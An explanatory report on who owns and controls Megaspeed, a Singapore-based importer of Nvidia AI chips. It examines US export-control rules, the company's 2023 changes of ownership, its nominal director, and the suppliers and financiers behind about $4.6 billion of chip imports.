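# Who owns Megaspeed, the $4.6 billion Nvidia chip importer in the C4ADS report "Covert Compute"

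## Background: chip export rules and what it means to own a company

Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. is a Singapore cloud company that rents out computing power from data centres. Press investigations have named it the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Under US export rules, a supplier could sell Nvidia's best chips to a data-centre company in Singapore or Malaysia without a licence, unless that company had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is a Chinese company, sales worth billions of dollars may have needed licences that the US government would ordinarily have refused, even for chips that never left Malaysia.

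The $4.6 billion import figure comes from Bloomberg and The New York Times. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, repeated it in *Covert Compute* and wrote that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton had already asked the Commerce Department, in an October 2025 letter, to investigate the company, including its "suspicious ownership". On 23 November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed and six related firms on a trade blacklist. Liang reported in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) that US and Singaporean investigations were still open the next day.

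A company like Megaspeed raises four questions: whose name is on the shares, who controls the company or receives its profits, who uses the chips, and whether any chips went to China. Answering one does not answer the others.

### What the controls cover

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do very large numbers of simple multiplications at once. AI developers wire thousands of them together in a data centre to train a model, then use more of them to run it. The US case for restricting them is mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, explained its reasoning in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS wrote that developers can use models trained on such chips to improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that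 China wants the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first imposed the controls on 7 October 2022, when it required licences to send advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China or Hong Kong. BIS treats Macau as a separate destination, according to its *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule*, so later rules name Macau alongside China.

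A year later BIS tightened the technical test. It now scores a chip by its "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, which is the threshold. The rule can also cover chips with lower scores if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023), Nvidia told investors in October 2023 that the new rule covered its A100, A800, H100 and H800 chips, among others. Nvidia had made the A800 and H800 versions for Chinese customers to comply with the 2022 limits.

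### The headquarters test

If export controls depended only on destination, a Chinese firm that cannot bring H100s into Shanghai could set up a subsidiary in Malaysia, buy the chips there and train its models over the internet. In the same 2023 rule, BIS therefore added a control based on who the buyer is.

Section 744.23(a)(3)(i) of the Export Administration Regulations took effect on 17 November 2023. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to countries that would otherwise need none, including Singapore and Malaysia, if the chips are for an entity "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in", Macau or a country in Group D:5. That group lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The text gives the example of "a PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider" operating in another country. BIS set a presumption of denial for companies with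 a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, so applications to supply them were unlikely to succeed.

Two features of this provision matter for a company with obscure owners. The first is that the licence requirement depended on what the supplier knew. BIS said it applied when the exporter knew at the time of shipment that the chips were going to such an entity, and elsewhere in the rule it treated a high degree of likelihood as knowledge. On that wording, a supplier with no reason to suspect a Chinese parent did not need a licence, even if such a parent was later discovered.

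The other is that the 2023 rule did not add definitions of its key terms, "headquartered" and "ultimate parent company", to the regulations' glossary. BIS instead asked the public to comment on how to define these entities and whether exporters could get the information needed to identify them. The test therefore came into force before anyone had settled how a seller should apply it to a private company with offshore shareholders.

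In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country. The rule also moved the headquarters test for those chips from § 744.23 to § 742.6. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items to Country Group*. This left exporters unsure whether the older headquarters test still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes.

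The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a year late, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May. The guidance states that the headquarters test had applied since November 2023 and still did. BIS reasoned that its non-enforcement policy covered only what the AI Diffusion Rule had added, and the headquarters test was older. Genuine data-centre operators that otherwise complied with the regulations could keep using the chips they already had until further notice. A follow-up, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), confirmed that the guidance also covered servers and other equipment containing the chips.

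eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the government's online text of the regulation as it stood in June 2026, still requires a licence for these chips "to or within any destination worldwide", and the paragraph containing that requirement does not mention headquarters. For the most powerful chips, the headquarters test now exists as BIS's statement of which part of the worldwide requirement it will enforce. Neither the paragraph nor the guidance repeats the condition about the exporter's knowledge, so on their face they leave a supplier less room to plead ignorance than the 2023 text did.

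People disagree about whether Chinese companies' chip purchases in the year in between were legal. Asia Times reported that Chinese firms had rushed to fit out data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, and cited industry estimates, reported by Reuters, that hundreds of thousands of banned chips may have reached Chinese-owned subsidiaries. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that BIS had potentially let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's newest chips legally. BIS says those purchases needed licences all along. The text supports BIS's position better, since its May 2025 announcement concerned the new rule's requirements and the headquarters test was not new. But BIS left this large question open for twelve months, so it will have trouble punishing sellers who guessed wrong.

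How far these rules apply to Megaspeed depends on when it bought the chips. C4ADS dates the imports from 2022 to 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a press account that counts them from the company's founding in 2023 through November 2025. On either dating, any purchases before 17 November 2023 came before the headquarters test existed, and roughly the last six months fell in the period of doubt after May 2025. The rules are much clearer for shipments between those dates, when a seller needed a licence if it knew that the buyer had a Chinese ultimate parent.

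### Owners, nominees and parents

The registered owner of a company is the person or company listed in the official record as holding its shares. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately controls or benefits from the company. Often these are the same. When they differ, the registered owner is a nominee, someone who holds shares or a directorship on another's behalf, usually under a private agreement that doesn't appear in any register. Nominees are lawful in many countries and have ordinary uses, such as protecting privacy or meeting a legal requirement for a local director. A shell company, which has no real business of its own, can also hold shares for someone else.

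The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of ownership, and it can be in a different country from the company it owns. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gives the example of Volvo, which is known as a Swedish carmaker but is majority-owned by the Chinese carmaker Geely. Under an ultimate-parent test, Volvo therefore counts as Chinese when it wants to buy GPUs. Volvo's parent is easy to identify because Geely's stake is public.

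Someone can also control a company without owning any of its shares. A lender that paid for the company's only valuable assets can usually dictate terms to it. So can a customer whose contract takes up its entire output, or a manager who signs everything on its behalf while the shareholders take no part in running it.

A hypothetical example shows how far company registers can help trace ownership. Suppose Kiln Compute, in Malaysia, orders 10,000 restricted chips. Kiln Holdings, in Singapore, owns Kiln Compute, and Grey Heron Ltd, registered in an offshore centre, owns Kiln Holdings. Grey Heron's shares are in the name of Ms Tan, a Singaporean accountant, who has signed a private agreement to hold them for Lantern Cloud, a company headquartered in Beijing. If the Malaysian and Singaporean registers list shareholders but the offshore one does not, a search would identify Grey Heron but not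 Ms Tan or Lantern Cloud.

| Company | What a search of its register finds | What the search misses |
|---|---|---|
| Kiln Compute (Malaysia) | Its directors, and Kiln Holdings as sole shareholder | Who owns Kiln Holdings, and who paid for the chips |
| Kiln Holdings (Singapore) | Its directors, and Grey Heron Ltd as sole shareholder | Who owns Grey Heron |
| Grey Heron Ltd (offshore) | Its name, its date of formation and a local agent | Ms Tan's shareholding, and her agreement with Lantern Cloud |

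A chip supplier that checks only its own customer finds a Malaysian company with a Singaporean parent. A supplier that checks further finds an offshore company and has to either stop there or ask who owns it. If it asks and Kiln provides Grey Heron's private list of shareholders, the supplier learns that a Singaporean accountant owns Grey Heron. All the documents up to this point are genuine, and none of them mention Lantern Cloud.

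Here BIS would presumably treat Lantern Cloud as the ultimate parent if it ever saw the agreement. The answer would be much less clear if Ms Tan instead held the shares for Mr Li, a private investor who lives in Shanghai. Kiln's beneficial owner would then be in China, but it would have no Chinese parent company. The regulation refers to the headquarters of an entity and of its ultimate parent company, and a private individual has no headquarters. Read literally, it would let Kiln buy its chips without a licence, unless BIS could show that Mr Li ran the business from Shanghai and that Kiln's true headquarters was therefore in China.

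Or suppose that Ms Tan owns Grey Heron outright, with her own money, while Lantern Cloud lends Kiln the money for the chips, rents all of them for five years and picks the managing director. The registers would be accurate and no nominee would be involved, but Lantern Cloud would still control Kiln in most ways that matter. The 2023 text leaves open whether that would make Lantern Cloud a "parent". In Megaspeed's case, then, loans, supply contracts and signatures deserve as much attention as the share registers.

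Other US rules use different tests. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in 2025, uses a threshold of 50% ownership by blacklisted parties, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* points out that an exporter can break the law by knowingly dealing with a front or shell for a blacklisted company even without an ownership link. In either case, someone must first find the facts, which can be difficult. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times said that ownership chains can run through several jurisdictions and that foreign governments have no duty to help Washington trace them.

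### Renting chips and diverting them

A company can use chips it doesn't own. Throughout the years when Megaspeed was buying chips, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could generally rent time on one outside China. Export controls developed to regulate goods that cross borders, and a rental moves no goods. The customer sends data and instructions over the internet, the chips process them in Malaysia or wherever they are, and the customer receives the results. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, call this remote access a path of least resistance for companies that cannot import the hardware.

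Epoch AI describes the arrangement as permitted, subject to restrictions on end use and screening against sanctions lists, so a provider could not simply rent to a blacklisted military laboratory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was already worried about the gap in 2023, when it asked for comments in a rule on whether to regulate cloud customers who train large models. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* added an official warning sign for providers that help certain foreign-headquartered companies train the most advanced models. In January 2026, BIS opened the way for case-by-case licences to sell some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. It required applicants to list remote users who were in China or several other countries, or had an ultimate parent there (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). By then, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring cloud access under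 export-control law. BIS did not issue a rule aimed at remote access itself until November 2026, after the purchases at issue here.

Diversion means sending goods to a destination or user other than the one declared or authorised. For example, a company diverts servers if it tells its supplier they are going to a data centre in Malaysia and then ships them on to Shenzhen without a licence. This was unlawful throughout this period, whoever owned the company.

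If Singaporeans really own Kiln Compute, renting its chips in Malaysia to Lantern Cloud was generally lawful. If Lantern Cloud owns Kiln, the supplier needed a licence to sell Kiln the chips, even though the racks, the users and the models trained on the chips would be the same. Kiln would break the law by shipping the chips to China without a licence, whichever of the two owns it.

Since a Chinese firm could get the same computing power by renting, the best justification for the headquarters test is probably that an independent cloud provider might cut the firm off if Washington changed the rules. Tang and Tran note that cloud providers meter their customers' use and can, in principle, end access in real time. A provider owned by its Chinese customers has a strong incentive to keep the machines running, so the justification is weaker when the provider is independent only on paper.

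The fullest public estimate of physical diversion comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. In April 2026 it estimated that smugglers had moved computing power equal to a median of about 660,000 H100 chips into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate excludes chips in other countries that Chinese customers use remotely.

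Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. First, it added up allegations of diverted or missing chips from indictments and press reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total down for claims that may be false and up for smuggling that nobody caught. Separately, it estimated sales on the Chinese grey market from the number of dealers and the volumes they handle. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but neither method provides much evidence about how many schemes stay hidden. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of diversion is discovered, but it allows for anything between 10% and 80%, and this uncertainty accounts for much of the width of the estimate's range.

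Epoch AI's list of allegations includes up to 50,000 chips for Megaspeed, the difference between the number reporters say it imported and the number Nvidia counted at its data centres. Those 50,000 chips would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, nearly two-fifths of the list's total. Epoch AI treats the allegation as uncertain, so its model allows the number of Megaspeed chips that reached China to be anywhere from zero to 50,000.

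## 2023: a Chinese games company's Singapore unit is sold twice

Megaspeed is older than its chip business. It has been on Singapore's company register since 2015, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), and for most of that time was called 7Road International, the overseas arm of the Chinese games company 7Road. Journalists who date Megaspeed's founding to 2023 are counting from the year it left 7Road.

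In March 2023, the Chinese games company 7Road sold its Singapore unit to Huang Le Limited, an offshore company controlled by the businesswoman Huang Le, known in English as Alice Huang. The unit became Megaspeed International that month, with Huang as managing director. In November, Huang Le Limited transferred all 10 million shares to Swiftdata, a Singapore company only weeks old, and Huang gave up her post. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean businessman, is now the sole director of both Swiftdata and Megaspeed.

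Most of this comes from the records of Singapore's company registry, the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), which Liang (2026) consulted for the Straits Times article *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. Bloomberg traced the offshore part in a December 2025 investigation, which Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarises. The legal home of 7Road's holding company is listed in *7Road Holdings Limited*, crhk.guru's copy of the company's entry in the Hong Kong register.

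| Owner | Period | Place of incorporation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7Road Holdings Limited | Until March 2023 | Cayman Islands | Thairath for the sale, crhk.guru for the place |
| Huang Le Limited | March to November 2023 | British Virgin Islands | Liang for the dates, Thairath for the place |
| Swiftdata | Since November 2023 | Singapore | Liang and AsiaOne |

Nobody seriously disputes this sequence. But a share register does not record what a buyer paid, where the money came from, or whether the buyer holds the shares for someone else, and the press accounts do not settle any of these points for either sale.

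### Who owned 7Road

Many Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong use a Cayman holding company, so 7Road's Cayman address is weak evidence of where it is based. The US test depends on where a parent has its headquarters, and The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) describes 7Road as a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company. The newspaper added that Megaspeed's later chip purchases would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary. Whether those purchases were legal therefore depends largely on whether 7Road really gave up the company in March 2023.

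7Road's largest shareholders are on public record only as of 31 December 2024, 21 months after the sale. The Hong Kong financial data service etnet listed the chairman, Meng Shuqi, with 19.2% of the shares, Hu Min with 14.9%, Shanghai Bao Hu Investment Management Center with 12.8%, the Chinese games group Zhejiang Century Huatong with 10.0%, and Song Shuxing with 6.9%. Together these five held almost 64%, and none had a majority.

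None of the five is a government body, but The New York Times reported that 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments. The Times relied on corporate records compiled by the data companies WireScreen and Sayari and on analysis by C4ADS. The newspaper did not name the state bodies or give the size of their stakes.

Both accounts can be right. State bodies may be among the smaller shareholders, or they may have invested in one of the larger ones. For example, if a provincial fund had supplied a fifth of the capital of a partnership that owned 12.8% of 7Road, its indirect interest in 7Road would be about 2.6%. A researcher could correctly list that province among 7Road's owners, although it might have no say in how the company was run. Without names and percentages, there is no way to tell whether the state's holdings gave it any power over 7Road.

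*The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) also uses corporate records to connect Megaspeed with Chinese state investment, which it calls "historical". If 7Road sold the whole company, all of 7Road's shareholders lost their interest in Megaspeed when it did. State investment in 7Road would then be evidence about Megaspeed's origins but not its present owner, unless the sale was a formality or some of the same investors kept an interest by another route.

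### Alice Huang, Kang Wei and the March sale

In March, 7Road sold its Singapore unit to a company controlled by Alice Huang. Before joining Megaspeed, Huang was executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road and had ties to state-backed firms, The New York Times reported.

A biography on a former employer's social media account said she had been a television reporter for Chinese state media and a private banker, but the newspaper could not confirm either job. She has since faced allegations of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

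The New York Times did not name the Shanghai fund. *Alice Huang's Rise* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, traces Huang's career to Hexi Investment, a Shanghai private equity firm, and places 7Road in the chain of companies around it. Hexi is probably the fund, although the newsletter says her career began there, which conflicts with the earlier jobs in television and banking.

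Hexi's founder, Kang Wei, made his name as a stock-market strategist, coming second in a national ranking of analysts in 2004. At 33 he took over a mutual fund company whose assets grew from 1.6 billion yuan to 30 billion yuan in under a year. He left in 2010 to set up Hexi. According to the newsletter, Hexi expanded from share trading into takeovers of listed companies, games, internet data centres and, in recent years, computing power overseas. The newsletter also reports that the same investors and partnerships recur in many of these deals, and it names Century Huatong, the games group that held a tenth of 7Road in 2024.

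One of Hexi's early deals ended in a penalty from China's securities regulator. CTB with Zhou Zhou report that in 2014 and 2015 Hexi helped finance an attempt by a businessman called Gu Guoping to take control of a listed company, which the newsletter calls Huizhou Technology. Hexi raised more than 1.8 billion yuan and traded the company's shares through several accounts.

Some of the money came through return swaps, in which a securities firm typically buys and holds shares but passes the gains and losses to its client. One Hexi fund put down 50 million yuan and obtained 150 million yuan from a securities firm this way. Hexi gave the trading instructions. The regulator found that the accounts together held more than 5% of the company for four months in 2015, peaking at 8.3%, and that Hexi had not made the disclosures the law requires above 5%.

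The case shows that Hexi knew how to control shares held in other names, but it is not evidence that anyone did the same with Megaspeed eight years later. The newsletter also reports that regulators held Kang responsible for disclosure failures at another listed company in 2025 and 2026, but those failures are not evidence of hidden control at Megaspeed either. Neither the ACRA records nor the accounts of the two sales name Kang as an owner of Megaspeed.

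Singapore filings show that Huang Le Limited became the company's registered owner in the March sale. They don't show who owned Huang Le Limited, because the British Virgin Islands does not publish companies' shareholders. According to Thairath, Bloomberg reported that Huang controlled Huang Le Limited, and its name and her position at Megaspeed both support that. Even if she did, she may have bought the unit for herself, with partners (perhaps from the investment circle she came from), or entirely on behalf of others. Her old job makes the last two possibilities worth investigating, though it would not be unusual for a former fund executive to buy a small company from a business she already knew.

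### Looking for James Tan

The Singaporean behind Megaspeed, whom the New York Times called "James Tan", is the Tan Yong Pong named in the company's filings. Cheong (2026), in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*, identifies Tan Yong Pong as "also known as James Tan", and Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, write that he goes by James. AsiaOne's articles spell his name "Tan Yong Peng" but give him the same posts at the same companies.

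Tan was 54 in October 2025. Cheong and Lim found in Singapore's records that he started his first two businesses in 1996 and several more later, most of which no longer exist. *¿Quién es James Tan?* (Estrada, 2026), a profile in the Mexican press, lists work in online games, lotteries, telecommunications, education and advertising. Estrada writes that Tan began doing business in China in about 2005 and in 2020 founded Moss Pond Holdings, a Hong Kong company whose purpose is unclear. Tan's LinkedIn profile lists a degree course in graphic design. None of this suggests experience with data centres, but his work in online games might explain how he came to know people at 7Road.

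Reporters could not find Tan. When The Straits Times visited his home address in Singapore in 2025, a family member said he did not live there and was believed to be in China. The New York Times placed him in Shanghai, based on business records and his social media account. A human resources manager at Megaspeed's office in Singapore's financial district, where only two employees were present, told the newspaper that Tan was never there. In November 2026 the family member would not say whether they had been in touch with him since.

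The search for Swiftdata led to other companies' offices. The New York Times traced the address of Tan's shell company to an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach him. In October 2025, The Straits Times found a professional services firm at Swiftdata's registered address in Jurong East, in the west of Singapore, quite possibly the same office. In April 2026, Swiftdata changed its address to a unit in Midview City, a business complex. When Liang went there in November, the unit was occupied by an interior design firm that had been there for more than four years. The firm's co-founder had never heard of Swiftdata or Megaspeed and thought somebody had used the address without the firm's knowledge.

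Some of this may be routine. Swiftdata, Megaspeed and the design firm all have the same company secretary, the officer who looks after a company's filings, and so does a fourth company at the same address. A secretary with several clients might have registered one of them at another's office. Swiftdata's use of an accountant's address is also ordinary, since a company that exists only to hold shares doesn't need an office. The Midview City address is odder, because the real tenant says nobody asked permission to use it.

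Tan also owns a company called Monster Investment. According to Cheong and Lim, its address, also in Jurong East, was a co-working space where a receptionist could find no record of it. ACRA records list Swiftdata, not Monster Investment, as Megaspeed's sole shareholder. It is not established whether Monster Investment has any stake in Swiftdata. The New York Times, citing corporate ownership documents, and Bloomberg reported that Tan owns the shell company that owns Megaspeed, but neither made clear whether he owns it directly.

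The human resources manager's account is harder to explain away than the addresses. She told The New York Times she had met few of Megaspeed's directors, most of whom were based in China and seldom came to Singapore. Yet The Straits Times reported that month that the register listed Tan as the only director. She may have been using "director" loosely to mean senior staff. If not, people in China whom employees regarded as directors were running the company without appearing in its filings.

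According to AsiaOne's *Owner of Megaspeed, once led by Jensen Huang's alleged lover Alice Huang* (2026), filings list a 29-year-old man born in China as the sole officer of Megaspeed's affiliates in the United States and Australia and as a director of those in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. A reporter followed an address in the filings to a small shop in Sydney, where a woman who said she was his mother told the reporter that he had nothing to do with Megaspeed in Singapore.

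Tan did surface in a statement that Megaspeed issued in his name on 12 November 2026, signed as chairman and chief executive. It announced that the company had hired a US law firm to review its compliance with export controls and count its chips. The signature shows that he is willing to put his name to the company's decisions, but it is weak evidence that he makes them, because a nominee director would sign too.

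### What the buyer would have had to pay

Megaspeed's year-end accounts roughly show what changed hands in November 2023. According to Liang, the company had assets of $32.9 million and liabilities of $22.9 million, for a net worth on paper of $10 million. It had almost no revenue. AsiaOne reported from the filings that Megaspeed lost about $21,000 that year and received $10 million in cash from financing activities.

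Since the company earned nothing, its net worth must have come almost entirely from its shareholders. It had 10 million shares, so the simplest explanation is that someone put in $10 million during 2023, at a dollar a share. If Huang Le Limited owned those shares and sold them in November, as AsiaOne's description of the transfer implies, it probably put in the money.

Tan would then have needed about $10 million to buy Megaspeed at book value. He may have had the money, borrowed it or agreed to pay later. But if he paid much less, Huang Le Limited gave away most of its investment after eight months, just before Megaspeed became an Nvidia partner. Sellers don't normally do that for strangers. The bank record of the payment would show more about the November sale than any share register can, but it is not public.

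This reasoning may be wrong because the accounts describe the company on 31 December, after the sale, and Swiftdata could have supplied the capital itself in the last weeks of the year. Tan's purchase might then have been cheap and normal, but it would be unclear where Swiftdata, a company formed in October, found $10 million by New Year. Megaspeed's auditors gave its accounts unqualified opinions, the most favourable kind, but an audit opinion does not certify that a shareholder is acting for itself.

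The accounts also make it unlikely that Megaspeed imported many chips before 2024. The company had $32.9 million in assets, of which only $5.7 million was cash, according to Thairath. It could not have bought servers on the scale that followed. The money for those came from elsewhere, after Tan had become the owner on paper.

### Four days later, an Nvidia partner

Four days after the November sale, Nvidia made Megaspeed an Nvidia Cloud Partner, according to Thairath's account of Bloomberg's investigation. Customers can rent Nvidia's hardware through these partners. Megaspeed's website has used the title to advertise access to systems built on the H100 and the newer GB200.

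Four days is a short time to vet a company with no revenue and a new owner, so Nvidia was almost certainly considering Megaspeed while Huang Le Limited still owned it, and may well have known that the sale was coming. It is not known whether Nvidia asked for a change of owner or Megaspeed arranged one to improve its chances.

The US rules give a possible motive for the timing. BIS announced the headquarters test in October 2023, the month Swiftdata was created. According to AsiaOne, Tan became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later. The test, which made the nationality of a company's parent relevant, took effect on 17 November. If the shares moved when Tan joined Megaspeed's board, Megaspeed acquired a Singaporean parent only days before that date.

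With Huang Le Limited as Megaspeed's registered owner, a careful supplier would have had to ask where Huang ran that company from, because a British Virgin Islands company often has no real office there. If she ran it from China, the sale might have needed a licence. With Swiftdata as the registered owner instead, the supplier would have found a Singapore company with a Singaporean director. Nvidia later told The New York Times that its compliance team had found Megaspeed to be owned and operated from outside China, "with no China shareholders", which is correct as a description of the share register.

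The same explanation does not fit the March sale, because the first chip controls, introduced five months earlier, did not yet depend on who owned the buyer. 7Road may have had commercial reasons to sell the unit, or its managers may have expected tighter rules.

Restructuring a company to satisfy a new rule is lawful and common, but the evidence on Huang suggests that control did not move with the shares, at least not straight away. According to the filings, she stopped being managing director in November 2023. The New York Times reported that she was at a bar in Taipei in June 2024 as a Megaspeed executive, and that she offered to bring over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), who promptly appeared. At some point she also described herself as Megaspeed's chief executive.

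Jensen Huang admitted in November 2026 to having had an affair with her. It is not clear when they met, so nothing public connects the relationship with Nvidia's decision in 2023.

Megaspeed says that Huang has had no role there since August 2025, 21 months after she sold the company and left its board (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). Buyers often insist that an executive stay on after selling a business. But Huang was meeting Nvidia's chief executive on Megaspeed's behalf while the registered owner, according to the company's human resources manager, never came to the office.

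## 2024 to mid-2025: who supplied and who financed the chips

Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Most of the money appears to have come from Alibaba, the Chinese internet and cloud company, which paid through a Singapore subsidiary for computing power in advance. Most of the hardware came from Aivres, a California company with ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US blacklist.

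No public record shows Alibaba owning shares in Megaspeed. If Alibaba controls the company, it does so as a creditor and customer.

### Where the $4.6 billion figure comes from

The $4.6 billion figure comes from Bloomberg, which published it in December 2025, although C4ADS credits both Bloomberg and the New York Times. According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg's reporters counted about 136,000 Nvidia chips in customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia, and more than half were from the Blackwell series, then Nvidia's latest. Crypto News Navigator says a firm called Big Trade Data compiled the data. The New York Times published the first count, of nearly $2 billion, two months before Bloomberg's.

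The average is about $33,800 a chip, including a share of the server around it. That is plausible given Megaspeed's internal records, which Reuters reviewed a year later. In those records, H100 servers cost about $30,600 per chip and the newer GB300 systems about $44,850, assuming the usual eight chips in an H100 server and 72 in a GB300 rack. Because more than half the chips were Blackwell, the average should probably have been above $33,800, so the true total may be somewhat higher. Bloomberg gave its figure only as a minimum, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) gives a range of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion.

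The New York Times counted only shipments to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, up to June 2025. Bloomberg also counted shipments to Indonesia and covered five more months. In the last of those months, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips worth about $787 million, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), which relays a later Bloomberg report. Imports into Indonesia may explain some of the remaining $1.8 billion difference between the two totals, and the companies that sell customs data may classify shipments differently.

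A third count, by Culper Research, also comes to $4.6 billion. Culper, a US firm that bets against companies' shares and publishes reports on them, counted only what Speedmatrix imported from December 2024 to January 2026 (Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp* reproduces Culper's summary). Unlike Bloomberg's count, Culper's leaves out Indonesia and the first six months of deliveries and includes two more months at the end, so the matching totals are a coincidence and neither confirms the other.

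Customs records that Bloomberg later cited show the first chips arriving in June 2024, though the imports are usually said to have started in 2022 or 2023. All $4.6 billion worth of chips therefore seems to have arrived in about a year and a half, after the headquarters test took effect.

### Speedmatrix and the other subsidiaries

Megaspeed set up Speedmatrix in early 2024. Between June 2024 and June 2025 it received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, The New York Times found in Malaysian records from the data platform ImportGenius. It bought the first billion dollars' worth in three months and roughly another billion in the next nine. Morgan Stanley expected Megaspeed to spend up to $3.2 billion more on Nvidia's best computers over the following year.

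The newspaper's reporters visited Speedmatrix, the company behind these purchases. Its address on the shipping records was a dilapidated shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. Employees of the law firm next door rarely saw anyone there. Speedmatrix's working office was in a shopping mall in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, behind reflective glass and fingerprint scanners. An administrator who came out for lunch told a reporter that it was not clear what the company did and that she had no contact with her bosses.

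This is weak evidence about the chips, because Speedmatrix rented space in other companies' data centres and needed few staff of its own. It is better evidence about control, because nothing suggests that anyone at Speedmatrix made the decision to spend $2 billion in a year.

Speedmatrix is one of Megaspeed's seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to the company's 2024 accounts, as reported in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). The five markets are probably Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, the United States and Australia, where company filings show Megaspeed affiliates. Besides Speedmatrix, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) names MSFusion in Malaysia and Megaspeed (Thailand). It also places PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia,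 but "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company, so this is more likely the Indonesian subsidiary.

Culper believes Megaspeed has at least one undeclared offshoot, a cloud company called Novagate. Novagate's website is nearly identical to Megaspeed's, and one of its directors shares an address with Megaspeed's headquarters. The shared address is weak evidence, since the headquarters is in a large office tower. The matching websites are stronger evidence, although two companies can hire the same designer. According to Culper, the server maker Giga Computing exported more than $500 million of Nvidia equipment to Speedmatrix and Novagate combined.

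### Aivres, Inspur's company in California

On 27 June 2024, Aivres Systems of San Jose, California, sent Speedmatrix servers containing Nvidia's H800 chips by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The shipment's declared value was $25,416,423. According to the internal records, Megaspeed's Singapore company agreed to pay $42 million for 166 H800 units, or about $253,000 each. At that price, the June shipment contained about 100 servers, with perhaps 800 chips.

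The H800, a cut-down H100 that Nvidia had made for China, was an odd purchase. A cloud company in Malaysia that could get the H100 had little reason to want the H800, which was no cheaper, since the H100 servers in Megaspeed's records cost about $245,000 each. Aivres may have been clearing servers meant for China, or the eventual users may already have had software tuned for the H800. Either explanation would suggest a business built around Chinese demand, but would not mean that the servers went to China.

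Aivres, a California company, changed its name from Inspur Systems after Washington blacklisted its Chinese parent, Inspur, in March 2023 for acquiring American technology to support China's military modernisation. The listing did not cover Aivres, which kept the highest level of partnership with Nvidia, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026). Legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could buy Nvidia's chips freely because it is based in California and records its sales as a US company. Nvidia is also based in California, so its sales to Aivres are not exports.

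The New York Times first reported, in October 2025, that most of Megaspeed's advanced chips came from Aivres. Culper later attributed 87% of them to Aivres, or $4.0 billion of the $4.6 billion it counted. Culper also calculated that the Chinese state owns a third of Aivres, which is below the 50% at which some US restrictions would apply. Kommersant cites a New York Times finding that Aivres exported about $3 billion of Blackwell computers to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. They went to Megaspeed and another cloud company in Malaysia, Aolani, which between them serve Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

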